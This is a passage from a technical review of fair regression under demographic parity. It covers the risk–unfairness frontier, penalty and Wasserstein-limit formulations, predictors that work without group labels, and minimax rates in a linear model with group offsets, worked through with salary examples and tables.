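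In the salary company, √R + √U equals 2 on the frontier and is larger everywhere else, so this sum shows whether a proposed rule is on the frontier. Raising group A alone by 2 thousand gives R = 2 and U = 1, and the roots add up to 2.41. Pulling all predictions halfway towards the overall average of 32 also halves the gap, so U is again 1, but it halves the differences within each group too. If predictions within a group have a standard deviation of 4 thousand, the risk is ¼ × (16 + 4) = 5, and the roots add up to 3.24.

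U(f*) is the only quantity in the equation that depends on the data, so Chzhen and Schreuder advise estimating it, drawing the curve and choosing a point on it. If the gap between two equally large groups is 1 thousand at every rank, U(f*) is 0.25, and with a noise variance of 25 the choice of α hardly affects accuracy. If the gap is 20 thousand, U(f*) is 100 and the choice matters much more. Full parity then raises the mean squared error from 25 to 125, while halving the gap raises it to 50.

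The curve is exact for f* but may not hold for a trained model, even if U is measured without sampling error. Suppose a model exaggerates the gap, predicting averages of 29 and 35 when the correct ones are 30 and 34. Its unfairness is 9 and its risk is 1. Narrowing the gap from 6 to 4 makes the model both fairer and more accurate. Improving fairness increases the risk only once the gap is below 4.

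### Penalties instead of limits

Many learning methods do not impose a limit on unfairness. They add a penalty to the error and minimise

R(f) + λ · U(f)

where the weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much risk the user would accept to remove one unit of unfairness. Chzhen and Schreuder show that this leads to the same family of predictors. Whatever level of unfairness the minimiser has, it must have the smallest risk at that level, so it is fα* for some α. The quantity to minimise is then

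U(f*) · [ (1 − √α)² + λα ]

Setting the derivative with respect to √α to zero gives √α = 1/(1 + λ), and therefore

α = (1 + λ)^(−2)

A weight of λ = 1, which counts a unit of unfairness the same as a unit of risk, halves the gap. Reaching α = 1/2 requires λ ≈ 0.41. Closing 90% of the gap requires λ = 9, and no finite weight achieves full parity.

The formula for α does not depend on U(f*), so the same λ closes the same share of the gap in every company, whether the gap is 1 thousand or 20 thousand. A user who needs the remaining gap to stay below a fixed amount therefore has to adjust λ to the data.

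The correspondence between penalties and limits depends on the frontier being convex, meaning that the plot of risk against unfairness has no dents. Chzhen and Schreuder point out that a frontier between two competing goals need not be convex. If it had a dent, no penalty weight would select the predictors inside it, although a limit on unfairness could. In this problem, every level with α above zero has its own weight.

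### Order within groups and the average prediction

Like f0*, every fα* preserves the order of people in the same group, because it is a weighted average of two predictors that rank them the same way. Chzhen and Schreuder note that Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley call this property "rational ordering" in classification.

People in different groups can still change places. In the earlier pair, at α = 1/4, the prediction for the person in group A rises from its optimal value of 37 to 38, and the prediction for the person in group B falls from 38 to 37. The two predictions cross at α = 9/16, when the gap between the groups has narrowed by 1 thousand, or a quarter. A company that wants to keep this pair in order must therefore keep more than half of the unfairness. Two people at the same rank in their own groups never change places, because the difference between them shrinks without changing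 sign.

The other property is average stability, which means that the average of the groups' mean predictions, weighted by w_s, is the same for every α. In the company with equally large groups, this average is 32.

With other weights, the average can change. In the earlier case where group A makes up 90% of the staff but both groups have equal weight, setting α = 1/4 raises average pay from 30.4 to 31.2 thousand, half the increase under full parity.

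Chzhen and Schreuder checked both properties on community crime data, using a randomized estimate of fα*. On test data, the estimate approximately preserved the order within groups. The average prediction stayed close to its original level at every α, with a standard deviation of at most 5% over 100 runs.

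## Other definitions of partial fairness, and predictors that cannot use group membership

Moving every prediction the same fraction of the way towards parity is the best policy only if unfairness is measured by squared W2 distance. Under other measures, the best partially fair predictor may leave most predictions unchanged and change a few a lot. The solution also changes when the predictor is not allowed to use the group label. US law often forbids this use in hiring and lending.

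### A penalty on the number of people who differ

Generali Lince and colleagues study two groups and minimise

R(f) + λ · D(ν₁, ν₂)

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the groups' distributions of predictions, the weights in R are population shares, and D is either W2² or total variation. With W2², the solution is again a mixture of f* and f0*. It shrinks every gap to w₁w₂/(w₁w₂ + λ) of its original size, so λ = ¼ halves the gap between two equally large groups.

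Total variation depends only on how many people in one group have a counterpart in the other with exactly the same prediction. Bringing two predictions closer together gains nothing unless they become equal. To find the best rule, match each member of one group with a member of the other, and take one such pair with optimal predictions h₁ and h₂. If their predictions stay different, it is best not to change them at all, which adds no error but incurs the penalty λ. If their predictions become equal, the best common value is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, which adds an error of w₁w₂(h₁ − h₂)² and avoids the penalty. The cheaper option costs

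min( λ, w₁w₂(h₁ − h₂)² )

Suppose that the groups are equally large and λ = 4 squared thousands. Equalizing a pair of predictions at 33 and 36 thousand adds ¼ × 9 = 2.25 to the pair's risk, which is less than 4, so both become 34.5 thousand. Equalizing a pair at 40 and 46 thousand would add 9, which is more than 4, so both predictions stay the same and the gap remains 6 thousand.

The best matching minimises the average of this cost, and it need not pair people of equal rank. Suppose half of group A has an optimal prediction of 30 and half 34, while group B is split between 34 and 38. Matching by rank leaves a gap of 4 in every pair, and equalising all the pairs has an average cost of 4. Matching the people at 34 with each other, at zero cost, and leaving those at 30 and 38 where they are has an average cost of λ/2. This is lower while λ is below 8, so nobody's prediction changes. Above 8,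 everybody moves by 2 thousand and parity is complete. A W2² penalty, by contrast, would close part of the gap at every λ.

Generali Lince and colleagues call the W2 approach egalitarian, because everyone shares the adjustment, and the total variation approach sufficientarian, because it secures equality for a majority. The second label fits loosely, because sufficientarians care whether people have enough, which the total variation approach does not measure. It does not equalize the pairs with the widest gaps, and these may include the worst-paid members of group A.

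### A limit on the distance between every two groups

Wang and colleagues cap the distance between any two groups at a chosen tolerance, where the distance can be W1, W2 or W∞. With two groups, the best solution again changes only the gaps at each rank and keeps the weighted average the same, but how it changes the gaps depends on which distance is used.

The added error at a rank grows with the square of the reduction in the gap there, so each further reduction of the same size adds more error than the last. Under a W1 limit, a reduction of a given size counts the same at every rank. The solution with the least added error therefore subtracts the same amount from every gap, stopping at zero, which statisticians call soft-thresholding. Under a W2 limit, a reduction counts in proportion to the size of the gap, so all gaps shrink by the same factor. Under a W∞ limit, the solution reduces every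 gap above the tolerance to the tolerance and leaves the others unchanged.

For example, suppose two equally large groups are 1 thousand apart in the lowest third of the ranks, 4 apart in the middle third and 7 apart in the top third. Halving each distance gives:

| Distance halved | Rule | New gaps | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1, from 4 to 2 | Subtract 2.5, stop at zero | 0, 1.5, 4.5 | 1.13 |
| W2, from 4.69 to 2.35 | Multiply by ½ | 0.5, 2, 3.5 | 1.38 |
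| W∞, from 7 to 3.5 | Clip at 3.5 | 1, 3.5, 3.5 | 1.04 |

The first two rules leave the same average gap of 2 thousand. Soft-thresholding does so with less error but leaves a larger gap at the top.

With three groups, a pairwise limit also distributes the adjustment differently from a limit on U. Suppose three equally weighted groups have averages of 28, 30 and 40 and are otherwise identical, and no two averages may be more than 8 apart. The lowest-risk solution changes the averages to 30, 30 and 38, which leaves the middle group where it was and gives a risk of 2.67. Shrinking all distances to the barycenter by the same factor until the outer groups are 8 apart gives averages of 29.6, 30.9 and 37.6, with a risk of 3.06.

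Wang and colleagues tested their method on 207,019 adults in California from the 2018 American Community Survey. A gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, predicted the logarithm of income from nine features such as education, occupation and sex. Race was not among the features, but the correction used it to define the groups.

The W2 gap between White and non-White adults was 0.19 on test data, which corresponds to incomes about 20% apart at the same rank. Setting the tolerance to zero removed more than 90% of the gap. R², the share of variance the model explained, fell by only 0.0078 from 0.582. A tolerance of about half the original gap avoided 61% of this loss.

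The exact trade-off curve implies that halving the gap instead of closing it should avoid 75% of the loss. Part of the shortfall is unrelated to fairness and arises because the method converts each prediction into an estimated rank and back, except when no adjustment is needed. Going from closing 1/29 of the gap to making no adjustment raises R² by 0.0008, which is a tenth of the whole loss, whereas the curve implies a rise of only about a thousandth of the loss.

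When White, Black and Asian adults were treated as separate groups, the largest gap at every tolerance was between Black and Asian adults. Comparing each minority only with the White majority would have missed this gap. Setting the tolerance to zero reduced the largest gap from 0.279 to 0.082 and lowered R² by 0.0099. These figures come from a single random split of the data and have no error bars.

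### Legal limits on using the group label

All the predictors so far need each person's group label. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The amendment was aimed at scoring applicants by their rank within their own racial group, and the fair optimum f0* also starts from a person's rank within their group.

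Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars creditors from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, with some exceptions. It also generally bars them from asking applicants about these characteristics, so a lender may not know which group an applicant belongs to.

### Why correcting a guessed label fails

Guessing each person's group from the other features and then applying the usual correction does not always work. Generali Lince and colleagues give a counterexample, restated here in terms of salaries. Two groups are equally large, and the features alone determine the optimal prediction. These predictions are spread evenly from 20 to 40 thousand in group A and from 30 to 40 thousand in group B. Given the true group labels, f0* spreads the predictions for both groups evenly from 25 to 40 thousand.

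Without group labels, membership must be guessed from the optimal prediction. Anyone with a prediction below 30 must belong to A. Above 30, members of B are twice as common as members of A, so the best guess is always B, and the half of A above 30 gets the correction meant for B. As a result, 25% of A and 50% of B have corrected predictions above 32.5. The same shares had predictions above 35 before the correction, so the correction does not narrow the gap between the groups at this point in the distribution.

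Requiring parity between the guessed groups does not ensure parity between the true groups either. In another of the paper's examples, a predictor that meets this requirement places 40% of one true group and 60% of the other in the same range of predictions.

### Two numbers per person

Vincent Divol and Solenne Gaucher solved the problem of exact parity without labels in 2024, and Generali Lince and colleagues, who include both of them, build on the result. It describes each person by two numbers. The first is the best prediction from the features alone. The second is a signed group probability:

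Δ(x) = P(A | x) / w_A − P(B | x) / w_B

Δ is positive if people with features x make up a larger share of group A than of group B, and negative if they make up a smaller share. In the example, Δ is 2 for people below 30 thousand and −⅔ for people above.

Where the two groups overlap, people with the same features receive the same prediction anyway, so only the surplus of one group over the other can violate parity. The method therefore matches people with positive Δ to people with negative Δ, counting each in proportion to the size of their Δ. A matched pair with predictions h₁ and h₂ receives the common value

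( |Δ₂| · h₁ + |Δ₁| · h₂ ) / ( |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| )

The person whose features give the stronger evidence of group membership moves further. If Δ is zero, the prediction stays the same.

In the example, the method matches each person below 30 with someone 10 thousand higher. Everyone below 30 gains 7.5 thousand, everyone above loses 2.5 thousand, and both groups end up spread evenly from 27.5 to 37.5. The risk is 18.75, compared with 8.33 for the aware predictor f0*. The method also changes the order within groups. A member of A with an optimal prediction of 29 gets 36.5, and another with 31 gets 28.5.

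The risk can be far higher if the features are only weakly related to the group. Suppose one feature determines the optimal predictions, which range evenly from 20 to 40 thousand, and the chance of belonging to A falls linearly from 51% at 20 thousand to 49% at 40 thousand. The group averages differ by only about 130, and an aware predictor could reach parity with a risk below 0.01.

Under parity, an unaware predictor has to predict 30 thousand for everyone, which gives a risk of 33.3. The people who receive any given prediction must be half from A and half from B. Since the chance of belonging to A falls linearly, their optimal predictions must average 30 thousand, so that is the best single prediction for them. Generali Lince and colleagues saw a similar collapse towards the overall average in simulations with weakly related features. A small tolerance avoids this collapse, because f* itself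 has an unfairness below 0.01 in this example.

With a W2² penalty, the gap in a matched pair shrinks to 1/(1 + λ(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|)) of its original size. Gaps shrink more where the features reveal more about group membership, whereas in the aware case every prediction moves the same fraction of the way to the fair one.

### The FAUST experiments

FAUST, the algorithm of Generali Lince and colleagues, estimates the two numbers with ordinary regression and classification. It then computes the best matching on a sample and trains a random forest to reproduce the resulting predictions for new people. It needs group labels for training but not for prediction. However, it adjusts each prediction using an estimated group probability, which a court might not accept even though the label itself is not used.

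They tested FAUST on simulated data and several real datasets, including Law School and Communities and Crime. Law School has 20,649 student records, and the task is to predict first-year grades with parity between White and non-White students. Communities and Crime has 1,994 US communities, and the task is to predict violent crime rates with parity between communities with and without a White majority. FairReg and FRAPPÉ are earlier unaware methods. The table shows results at the strictest fairness setting as multiples of the values without any correction:

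| Method | Law School: squared error | Law School: W2 gap | Crime: squared error | Crime: W2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST, aware | 1.03 | 0.11 | 1.64 | 0.13 |
| FAUST, unaware | 1.05 | 0.11 | 1.90 | 0.09 |
| FairReg | 1.06 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| FRAPPÉ | 1.52 | 0.68 | 2.37 | 0.35 |
| Correction of a guessed label | 1.03 | 0.37 | 1.71 | 0.23 |

The identity relating the risk of f0* to U(f*) roughly predicts the difference between the datasets. With outcomes scaled from −1 to 1, the original gap in Law School was 0.028 and 84.6% of the students were White, so U is about 0.0001, or 1% of the original squared error of 0.009. In the crime data, the gap was 0.31, so U could be as large as 0.024, more than the original error of 0.022.

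FAUST's clearest advantage over FairReg is its smaller remaining gap. The difference in error on the crime data is within the variation between runs, and FairReg's error was slightly lower in a second set of runs (0.043 against 0.045). The versions of FAUST with a W2 penalty achieved better trade-offs than those with a total variation penalty, even when total variation was the measure. A likely reason is that the total variation rule relies on exactly equal predictions, which a model trained on a sample rarely produces.

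### Parity among people of equal ability

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* keeps the W2 distance and the group label but compares groups only at equal levels of an underlying trait. In its running example, which predicts students' grades, this trait is the student's ability. Ability is independent of the group and can be determined from the features and the group label together. A prediction is counterfactually fair if its distribution would be the same had the student belonged to another group, with the same ability but a new random draw of luck. The paper proves that this condition is equivalent to demographic parity at every level of ability.

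The geometric lemma therefore applies at each level separately. The fair optimum takes a student's rank among members of the same group with the same ability and averages the groups' predictions at that rank. The best partially fair predictor again mixes f* with this fair optimum, so the trade-off curve keeps its shape.

Learning this predictor from data is harder, because ability is continuous and hardly any two students have the same level. The paper's method divides ability into L intervals. Differences within an interval cause an error of order 1/L, and having only about n/L students in each causes an error of order √(L/n). The two errors balance when L is of order n^(1/3), so both the unfairness and the excess risk are of order n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

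No method can do better in the worst case. The paper proves that for every method there is a distribution, with bounded predictions that change smoothly with ability, on which the expected squared distance from the fair optimum is at least a constant times n^(−1/3). Halving this bound takes eight times as much data, whereas halving the risk in ordinary linear regression takes twice as much.

How well the correction works depends on how well one can estimate ability. The paper compares Black and White students in law school data and estimates ability in two ways. With one of these, an explicit causal model, the correction reduced unfairness at equal ability to 0.9% of its original level and raised the root mean squared error by 5.4%. A correction for ordinary demographic parity left 8.8% of the original unfairness and raised the error by 5.2%.

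When a neural network estimated ability, the counterfactual correction raised the error by only 0.2%, but it left 20% of the unfairness between Black and White students of equal ability and 77% of the overall unfairness. If ability is independent of group, parity at every level of ability implies parity overall. The 77% that remained therefore suggests that the network's estimates of ability differed between the two groups.

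## The minimax price of fairness with limited data

A company that has only a sample does not know f*, so it knows neither the best partially fair predictor, fα*, nor the limit α·U(f*) that its own predictor must respect. Chzhen and Schreuder ask how small the risk can be if a method must respect this limit anyway. The larger of the price of fairness and the price of estimation determines the answer. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) also studies the frontier between fairness and accuracy with finite samples.

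### Valid estimators

Statisticians call a learning method an estimator. Chzhen and Schreuder call an estimator valid if its predictor f̂ satisfies

P( U(f̂) ≤ α · U(f*) ) ≥ 1 − ε for every distribution in the class

The probability refers to the random draw of the sample, and ε is the chance of failure that the user tolerates, such as 5%.

Predicting 32 thousand for everybody, whatever the sample, is valid for any α, because a constant prediction has no unfairness. Ordinary least squares is not valid if α is below 1, because with plenty of data its unfairness approaches U(f*), which is above the allowed limit whenever the groups differ.

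The condition is strictest for distributions where the groups do not differ, so that U(f*) = 0. If the class contains such a distribution, the limit there is zero, and a valid estimator must return a predictor that achieves exact parity with probability at least 1 − ε over samples from it.

Validity concerns how often a predictor exceeds the limit, not by how much. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) instead gives finite-sample guarantees on the size of the violation, for a constraint that requires parity only at chosen quantile levels or cut-offs.

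The risk guarantees in this framework are also stated as probabilities. Ma, Verchand and Samworth (2024), in *High-probability minimax lower bounds*, argue for such statements because an average loss can hide how often very large losses occur. Mourtada prefers the average for linear regression because a single number is easier to determine exactly, but acknowledges that it gives little information about rare, very bad samples. An average guarantee would be weak for a fairness limit, since an estimator could meet the limit on average and still break it in many samples.

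### The general lower bound

Let δ_n be the unconstrained minimax rate. For any method, fair or not, the class contains a distribution on which the risk is at least δ_n with some fixed probability q. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that for every valid estimator the class contains a distribution on which

R(f̂) ≥ max{ δ_n , (1 − √α)² · U(f*) }

with probability at least q or 1 − ε, whichever is smaller. They call δ_n the price of statistical estimation and the other term the price of fairness.

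The proof is short. The unconstrained bound applies to every estimator, including valid ones. A valid estimator f̂ also meets the limit with probability at least 1 − ε, and whenever it does, its risk is at least (1 − √α)²·U(f*), the risk of fα*.

If the class contains a distribution on which the price of fairness is at least δ_n, then the price of fairness is the maximum on that distribution, and the comparison with fα* proves the bound. Otherwise, δ_n is the maximum on every distribution in the class, and the unconstrained bound is enough. The argument does not require a linear model, only the earlier condition that rules out ties.

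The comparison with fα* holds on every distribution in the class, so the result on the price of fairness is stronger than a worst-case statement. The company's two groups are equally large, and their optimal predictions average 30 and 34 thousand. If α = 1/4 and ε = 5%, every valid estimator has a risk of at least 1 squared thousand in at least 95% of samples, regardless of sample size.

However, the combined bound is weaker than it looks, because a single distribution with a very unfair f* is enough to satisfy it. In a linear model whose group offsets can be arbitrarily far apart, such a distribution always exists when α is below 1, and the bound can be proved without using δ_n.

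One can repair this by applying the theorem only to distributions with U(f*) = u for a fixed u. An estimator that is valid on the whole class is also valid on this smaller one, where the price of fairness is (1 − √α)²·u. The p coefficients of the features are still unknown, so the unconstrained rate is at least of order σ²p/n. If there are no more groups than features, this is the same order as the rate for the whole model, σ²(p + K)/n. The price of fairness and the error from limited data are therefore both unavoidable at every level of unfairness.

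### Why more data do not remove it

As the sample grows, δ_n shrinks to zero but the price of fairness does not change. An ordinary minimax risk vanishes because estimators can get ever closer to f*. Here f* violates the fairness limit, so a valid estimator has to stay some distance from it, even when there is enough data to estimate f* almost perfectly.

Chzhen and Schreuder compare this with robust statistics, where some of the data are arbitrary outliers. In *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), Chen, Gao and Ren find that the minimax rate is the larger of the rate for clean data and a term that depends on the share of outliers. In most of their problems this term is on the order of the share squared, so with 10% outliers the error stays on the order of 0.01 however large the sample. Below a certain share, outliers do not affect the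 rate.

Similarly, the limit on unfairness does not change the rate as long as (1 − √α)²·U(f*) is smaller than δ_n. But the company chooses α, unlike a statistician, who has to accept the outliers in the data.

The bound also depends on f*, whereas a standard minimax risk is one number for the whole class. Here the worst-case price of fairness over the class is infinite for every α below 1, because the offsets can be arbitrarily far apart. Chzhen and Schreuder therefore let the bound vary with U(f*). The company cannot know the bound in advance and has to estimate U(f*) from its data.

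### Linear regression with group offsets

Chzhen and Schreuder show that a valid estimator can reach the lower bound, up to a constant factor, in the model

Y = ⟨X, β*⟩ + b*_S + ξ

Y is the outcome, ⟨X, β*⟩ is the weighted sum of p features with coefficients β*, b*_S is the offset of the person's group, and ξ is noise. The features are Gaussian with mean zero, may be correlated in any way, and have the same distribution in all K groups. The noise is Gaussian with known variance σ², which is the same in every group. Each group's weight is its share of the sample, n_s/n.

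*Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model* (Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2022) illustrates the model with salaries. If the features are working hours, the coefficient is the hourly wage and the offset is the base salary. The base salary can differ between men and women, but the hourly wage and the distribution of hours must be the same. Models with group-specific slopes allow the hourly wage to differ.

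Because the features have mean zero, a group's offset equals its average optimal prediction, so the company's offsets are 30 and 34. The groups' distributions differ only by a shift, and U(f*) is simply the weighted variance of the offsets:

U(f*) = Σ w_s · ( b*_s − b̄ )², where b̄ = Σ w_s · b*_s

The best partially fair predictor keeps the coefficients and moves every offset towards b̄, from b*_s to √α·b*_s + (1 − √α)·b̄.

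The method does this with estimates. It estimates the coefficients and offsets by least squares, then moves the estimated offsets towards their weighted average, keeping a share √τ of each deviation. Let Û be the weighted variance of the estimated offsets before they are moved. The resulting predictor has an unfairness of exactly τ·Û, which the company can compute without knowing how the features are distributed. The estimated coefficients may be wrong, but they contribute the same distribution of predictions to every group.

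For the same reason, equal offsets guarantee exact parity in this model. There is no such guarantee in richer models. Fukuchi and Sakuma note that if the distribution of the features and groups is unknown, only a constant predictor can guarantee exact parity.

### Why the offsets need extra shrinkage

The company knows the unfairness Û of its own predictor but not the limit α·U(f*). Setting τ = α, the obvious choice, leaves an unfairness of α·Û, which exceeds the limit whenever Û is larger than U(f*).

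With two groups, that happens whenever the estimated gap is wider than the true one. The estimate follows a normal distribution centred on the true gap, so it happens in at least half of all samples. Suppose the company estimates a gap of 5 thousand instead of 4 thousand. With α = 1/4, it halves the gap to 2.5 thousand, but the limit allows only 2 thousand. With more groups, Û is also too high on average, by about σ²(K − 1)/n, because estimation errors spread the offsets out.

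Chzhen and Schreuder therefore subtract a safety margin before they shrink. The square root of U(f*) is the standard deviation of the true offsets, and √Û is that of the estimated ones. The two cannot differ by more than the root mean square of the estimation errors. Let κ be a number that these errors exceed only rarely. The rule for τ then amounts to

√U(f̂) = √α · ( √Û − κ ) if √Û is larger than κ, and 0 otherwise

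Unless the errors exceed κ, √Û − κ is at most √U(f*), so the predictor respects the limit.

If √Û is below κ, the method gives all groups the same offset, which means full parity. When the estimated differences are no larger than the noise, the true offsets may well be equal, and then only a predictor with exact parity is valid. Similarly, an analyst may drop a group difference that is not statistically significant.

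The margin also limits the damage to accuracy. The square root of the risk is at most κ, for the estimation errors, plus the typical distance by which the method moves the estimated offsets:

√R(f̂) ≤ κ + √Û − √α·( √Û − κ )

Replacing √Û by its largest plausible value, √U(f*) + κ, gives

√R(f̂) ≤ (1 − √α)·√U(f*) + 2κ

The same bound holds when the method imposes full parity, though Chzhen and Schreuder state it with a slightly larger multiple, 2(1 + √α)κ. Their theorem guarantees that the fairness limit and this risk bound hold in the same samples.

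### The matching rate

The squared margin κ² is of order σ²(p + K)/n. Chzhen and Schreuder also prove that no method, fair or not, has a worst-case risk of smaller order.

The proof uses a set of candidate values for the coefficients and offsets. The candidates are far enough apart that no predictor can have a small risk for two of them at once, so a method with a small risk for each candidate would in effect identify the true one. But they are so close together that n noisy observations are not enough to distinguish them reliably. The number of candidates grows exponentially with p + K, which is why the bound grows with the number of unknowns.

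The upper and lower bounds together give the minimax rate

max{ σ²(p + K)/n , (1 − √α)² · U(f*) }

At the level of rates, as Fukuchi and Sakuma point out, guaranteeing fairness does not make estimation harder in this model.

Suppose the company uses ten features, so p = 10 and K = 2, with σ² = 25, U(f*) = 4 and α = 1/4. Ignoring constants, the price of estimation is 25 × 12/n = 300/n, and the price of fairness is ¼ × 4 = 1. The two are equal at n = 300:

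| Sample size n | Price of estimation | Price of fairness | Larger price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 4.0 | 1.0 | Estimation |
| 300 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Fairness |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Fairness |

With 75 people, a larger sample would reduce the risk far more than a looser fairness limit would. With 3,000, even knowing f* exactly would reduce the risk only a little. Near n = 300, the sample size and the fairness limit both matter. We cannot determine from a rate whether the risk is closer to the larger of their two contributions or to the sum, because these differ by at most a factor of 2.

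The crossing point is n = σ²(p + K) / [ (1 − √α)²·U(f*) ], which depends strongly on α. Under full parity the price of fairness is 4, and it dominates from n = 75. If the company keeps half of the unfairness, the price is 0.34 and the crossing point is about 870. If it keeps three quarters, the price is 0.07 and the crossing point is about 4,200. The crossing point also depends on the size of the original gap. With a gap of 1 thousand instead of 4 thousand, U(f*) is 0.25, and the price of halving the gap dominates only from n = 4,800.

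### How far apart the constants are

These crossing points treat every constant as 1. The proven constants are very different. The margin in the theorem is

κ² = (σ²/n) · [ 8(p + K) + 16(√p + √K)·√t + 32t ]

where t sets the confidence, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−t/2). For 95% confidence t is about 8.8. With ten features and two groups, the bracket is then about 593, compared with the 12 in the simple rate.

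At n = 300 this gives κ ≈ 7 thousand. Since √Û is half the estimated gap, the method would impose full parity unless the company estimated a gap of more than 14 thousand, while the true gap is 4 thousand. The margin falls below √U(f*) = 2 thousand only with about 3,700 people. The theorem also requires at least about 2,660 people here, so it does not cover n = 300.

The lower bound errs in the other direction. It guarantees only that for every method there are coefficients and offsets for which the risk is at least

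σ²(p + K) / (1,536·n)

with a probability of at least 1/12. At n = 300 this is 0.00065 squared thousands. The loss comes from the information-theoretic argument. For 12 unknowns, the counting result behind it guarantees just two candidates.

Without the confidence terms, the theorem's upper bound on the price of estimation is 72 times σ²(p + K)/n when α = 1/4, which is about 110,000 times the lower bound. The true price is close to the simple rate. For this model, an exact calculation gives unconstrained least squares an average risk of 1.04 at n = 300, compared with a simple rate of 1.

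The constant for the price of fairness, by contrast, is exact. As the sample grows and the price of estimation fades, the bounds on the total risk therefore converge. For the company with α = 1/4 and 95% confidence, they are:

| Sample size n | Lower bound on total risk | Upper bound on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 59 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 9.7 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 | 1.5 |

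The guarantee at n = 3,000 is worse than what ignoring the features achieves. If predictions within each group have a standard deviation of 4 thousand, predicting 32 thousand for everyone satisfies parity and has a risk of 20. The sharper multiple 2κ would lower the upper bound from 59 to about 30, which is still worse than this constant prediction.

"Optimal up to constants" therefore leaves open the question a practitioner is most likely to ask, which is whether another valid method would do much better on the data at hand. For two groups one can answer it by direct calculation. The estimated gap is normal around the true gap, with a standard error of about 0.59 thousand at n = 300. A rule that subtracts some margin from this estimate and then halves what remains gives the following results when the true gap is 4:

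| Margin subtracted from the estimated gap | Average remaining gap | Average risk | Samples that break the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 1.96 standard errors (1.15) | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.5% |
| Simple rate, κ² = σ²(p + K)/n (2.0) | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.03% |
| The theorem's margin (14) | 0 | 5.0 | 0% |

The rule with 1.96 standard errors is valid with ε = 5%, because even in the worst case, when the true gap is zero, it breaks the limit in 5% of samples. Its risk is about half that of the rule with the theorem's margin.

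All three margins shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The simple rate is larger than necessary because it grows with the number of features, although only errors in the offsets can break the limit. With more groups, a margin must allow for errors in more offsets at once.

### The simulations

Chzhen and Schreuder tested the method on artificial data from their own model, with ten features, five groups and 500 observations. The noise variance was 1, the features were uncorrelated, and the offsets alternated between a high and a low value. In one design each group had 100 members, and in the other the groups had 5, 45, 100, 100 and 250.

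They set the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to √U(f*) at 0.2, 0.5 and 2, which made U(f*) 25, 4 and 0.25 respectively. For each setting, they drew 50 samples and compared the naive choice τ = α with the corrected one across the whole range of α.

The naive choice broke the fairness limit in almost half of the runs, as expected from an estimate that is too high about as often as it is too low. At the highest noise level, its unfairness was also too high on average. The bias σ²(K − 1)/n is 0.008 in these simulations, which is negligible next to 25 but about 3% of 0.25. The corrected choice consistently kept unfairness down, but its risk was consistently higher.

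However, the corrected choice in these runs did not use the theorem's margin. Chzhen and Schreuder found that margin too pessimistic and replaced it with κ² = σ²(p + K)/n. The difference is large. If the estimate Û happens to be exact, the predictor uses the following shares of the unfairness that the limit allows, with the theorem's margin set for 95% confidence:

| Noise relative to √U(f*) | U(f*) | Simple margin | The theorem's margin |
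|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 93% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 83% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 43% | 0% |

With the original margin, the method would have imposed full parity at the highest noise level whatever the value of α. The table also shows that caution adds the most risk when the groups differ little compared with the noise. In that case, the method removes much more unfairness than the user asked for. The simple margin hardly matters when the difference between groups is large compared with the noise.

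The simulations therefore support the form of the correction but do not test the theorem. The theorem does not cover the smaller margin, and with ten features and five groups it requires a sample size above 2,200 at any confidence level.

Unequal group sizes made almost no difference to the average results and affected only their variability, because the risk weights each group by its size. The smallest group's offset is estimated from five people, so its variance is about σ²/5, but the group's weight is only 5/500. It therefore contributes about σ²/500 to the risk, the same as every other group.

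If all groups had equal weight, the offsets' contribution to the price of estimation would stay at 0.010 in the balanced design but rise to about 0.049 in the unbalanced one. Weighting by size does not improve the estimate for the small group. Its offset still has a standard error of about 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the largest group, and neither the risk nor U gives this error much weight.

### Unknown noise and real data

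The margin depends on the noise level σ. If the company knows only an upper bound on σ, Chzhen and Schreuder show that it can use this bound instead and keep the guarantee, but a loose bound makes the margin larger. For example, if the company's bound on the noise in salaries is 10 thousand and the true level is 5 thousand, the margin doubles, and the company needs four times as much data to bring it back to its original size. Chzhen and Schreuder leave open how to choose the margin without any prior knowledge of σ.

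They also applied the least-squares method to the Communities and Crime data, where the features are not Gaussian and are distributed differently across groups. To bring the data closer to the model, they centred each group's features by subtracting their averages. If one group has higher average values of a feature that raises the prediction, centring moves that difference into the group's offset, where the method can shrink it. The offset model can therefore handle differences in average features if the company can estimate those averages well.

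The method performed reasonably well over 100 random splits of the data. At moderately low values of α, it had a better trade-off than a general post-processing step applied to a nearest-neighbour predictor, which averages the outcomes of the most similar communities. But it could not reach very low levels of unfairness, because it only shifts each group's predictions. A shift changes their average but not the shape of their distribution, so any difference in spread between the groups remains.

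A random forest with the same post-processing step did better than both at every level of fairness. That step does not use the linear model. Chzhen and Schreuder prove bounds on its error but leave open whether those bounds are optimal.

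## Error measured from the best fair predictor

A company that must reach full parity cannot bring its risk below U(f*), however much data it collects, because risk measures the distance from f*. Fukuchi and Sakuma measure the distance from the fair optimum f0* instead:

D(f) = Σ w_s · E[ (f(X, S) − f0*(X, S))² | S = s ]

This score excludes the added risk that comes from requiring fairness and measures only the error in learning the best fair predictor, f0*, from data. Since f0* scores zero, the score of a good method approaches zero as the sample grows, as in ordinary regression.

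### Two scores for the same predictor

Take the company with two equally large groups, offsets of 30 and 34 thousand, ten features and a noise variance of 25. It runs least squares and then gives both groups the average of the two estimated offsets, which guarantees parity in this model. The table compares this predictor with plain least squares, averaged over samples, in squared thousands:

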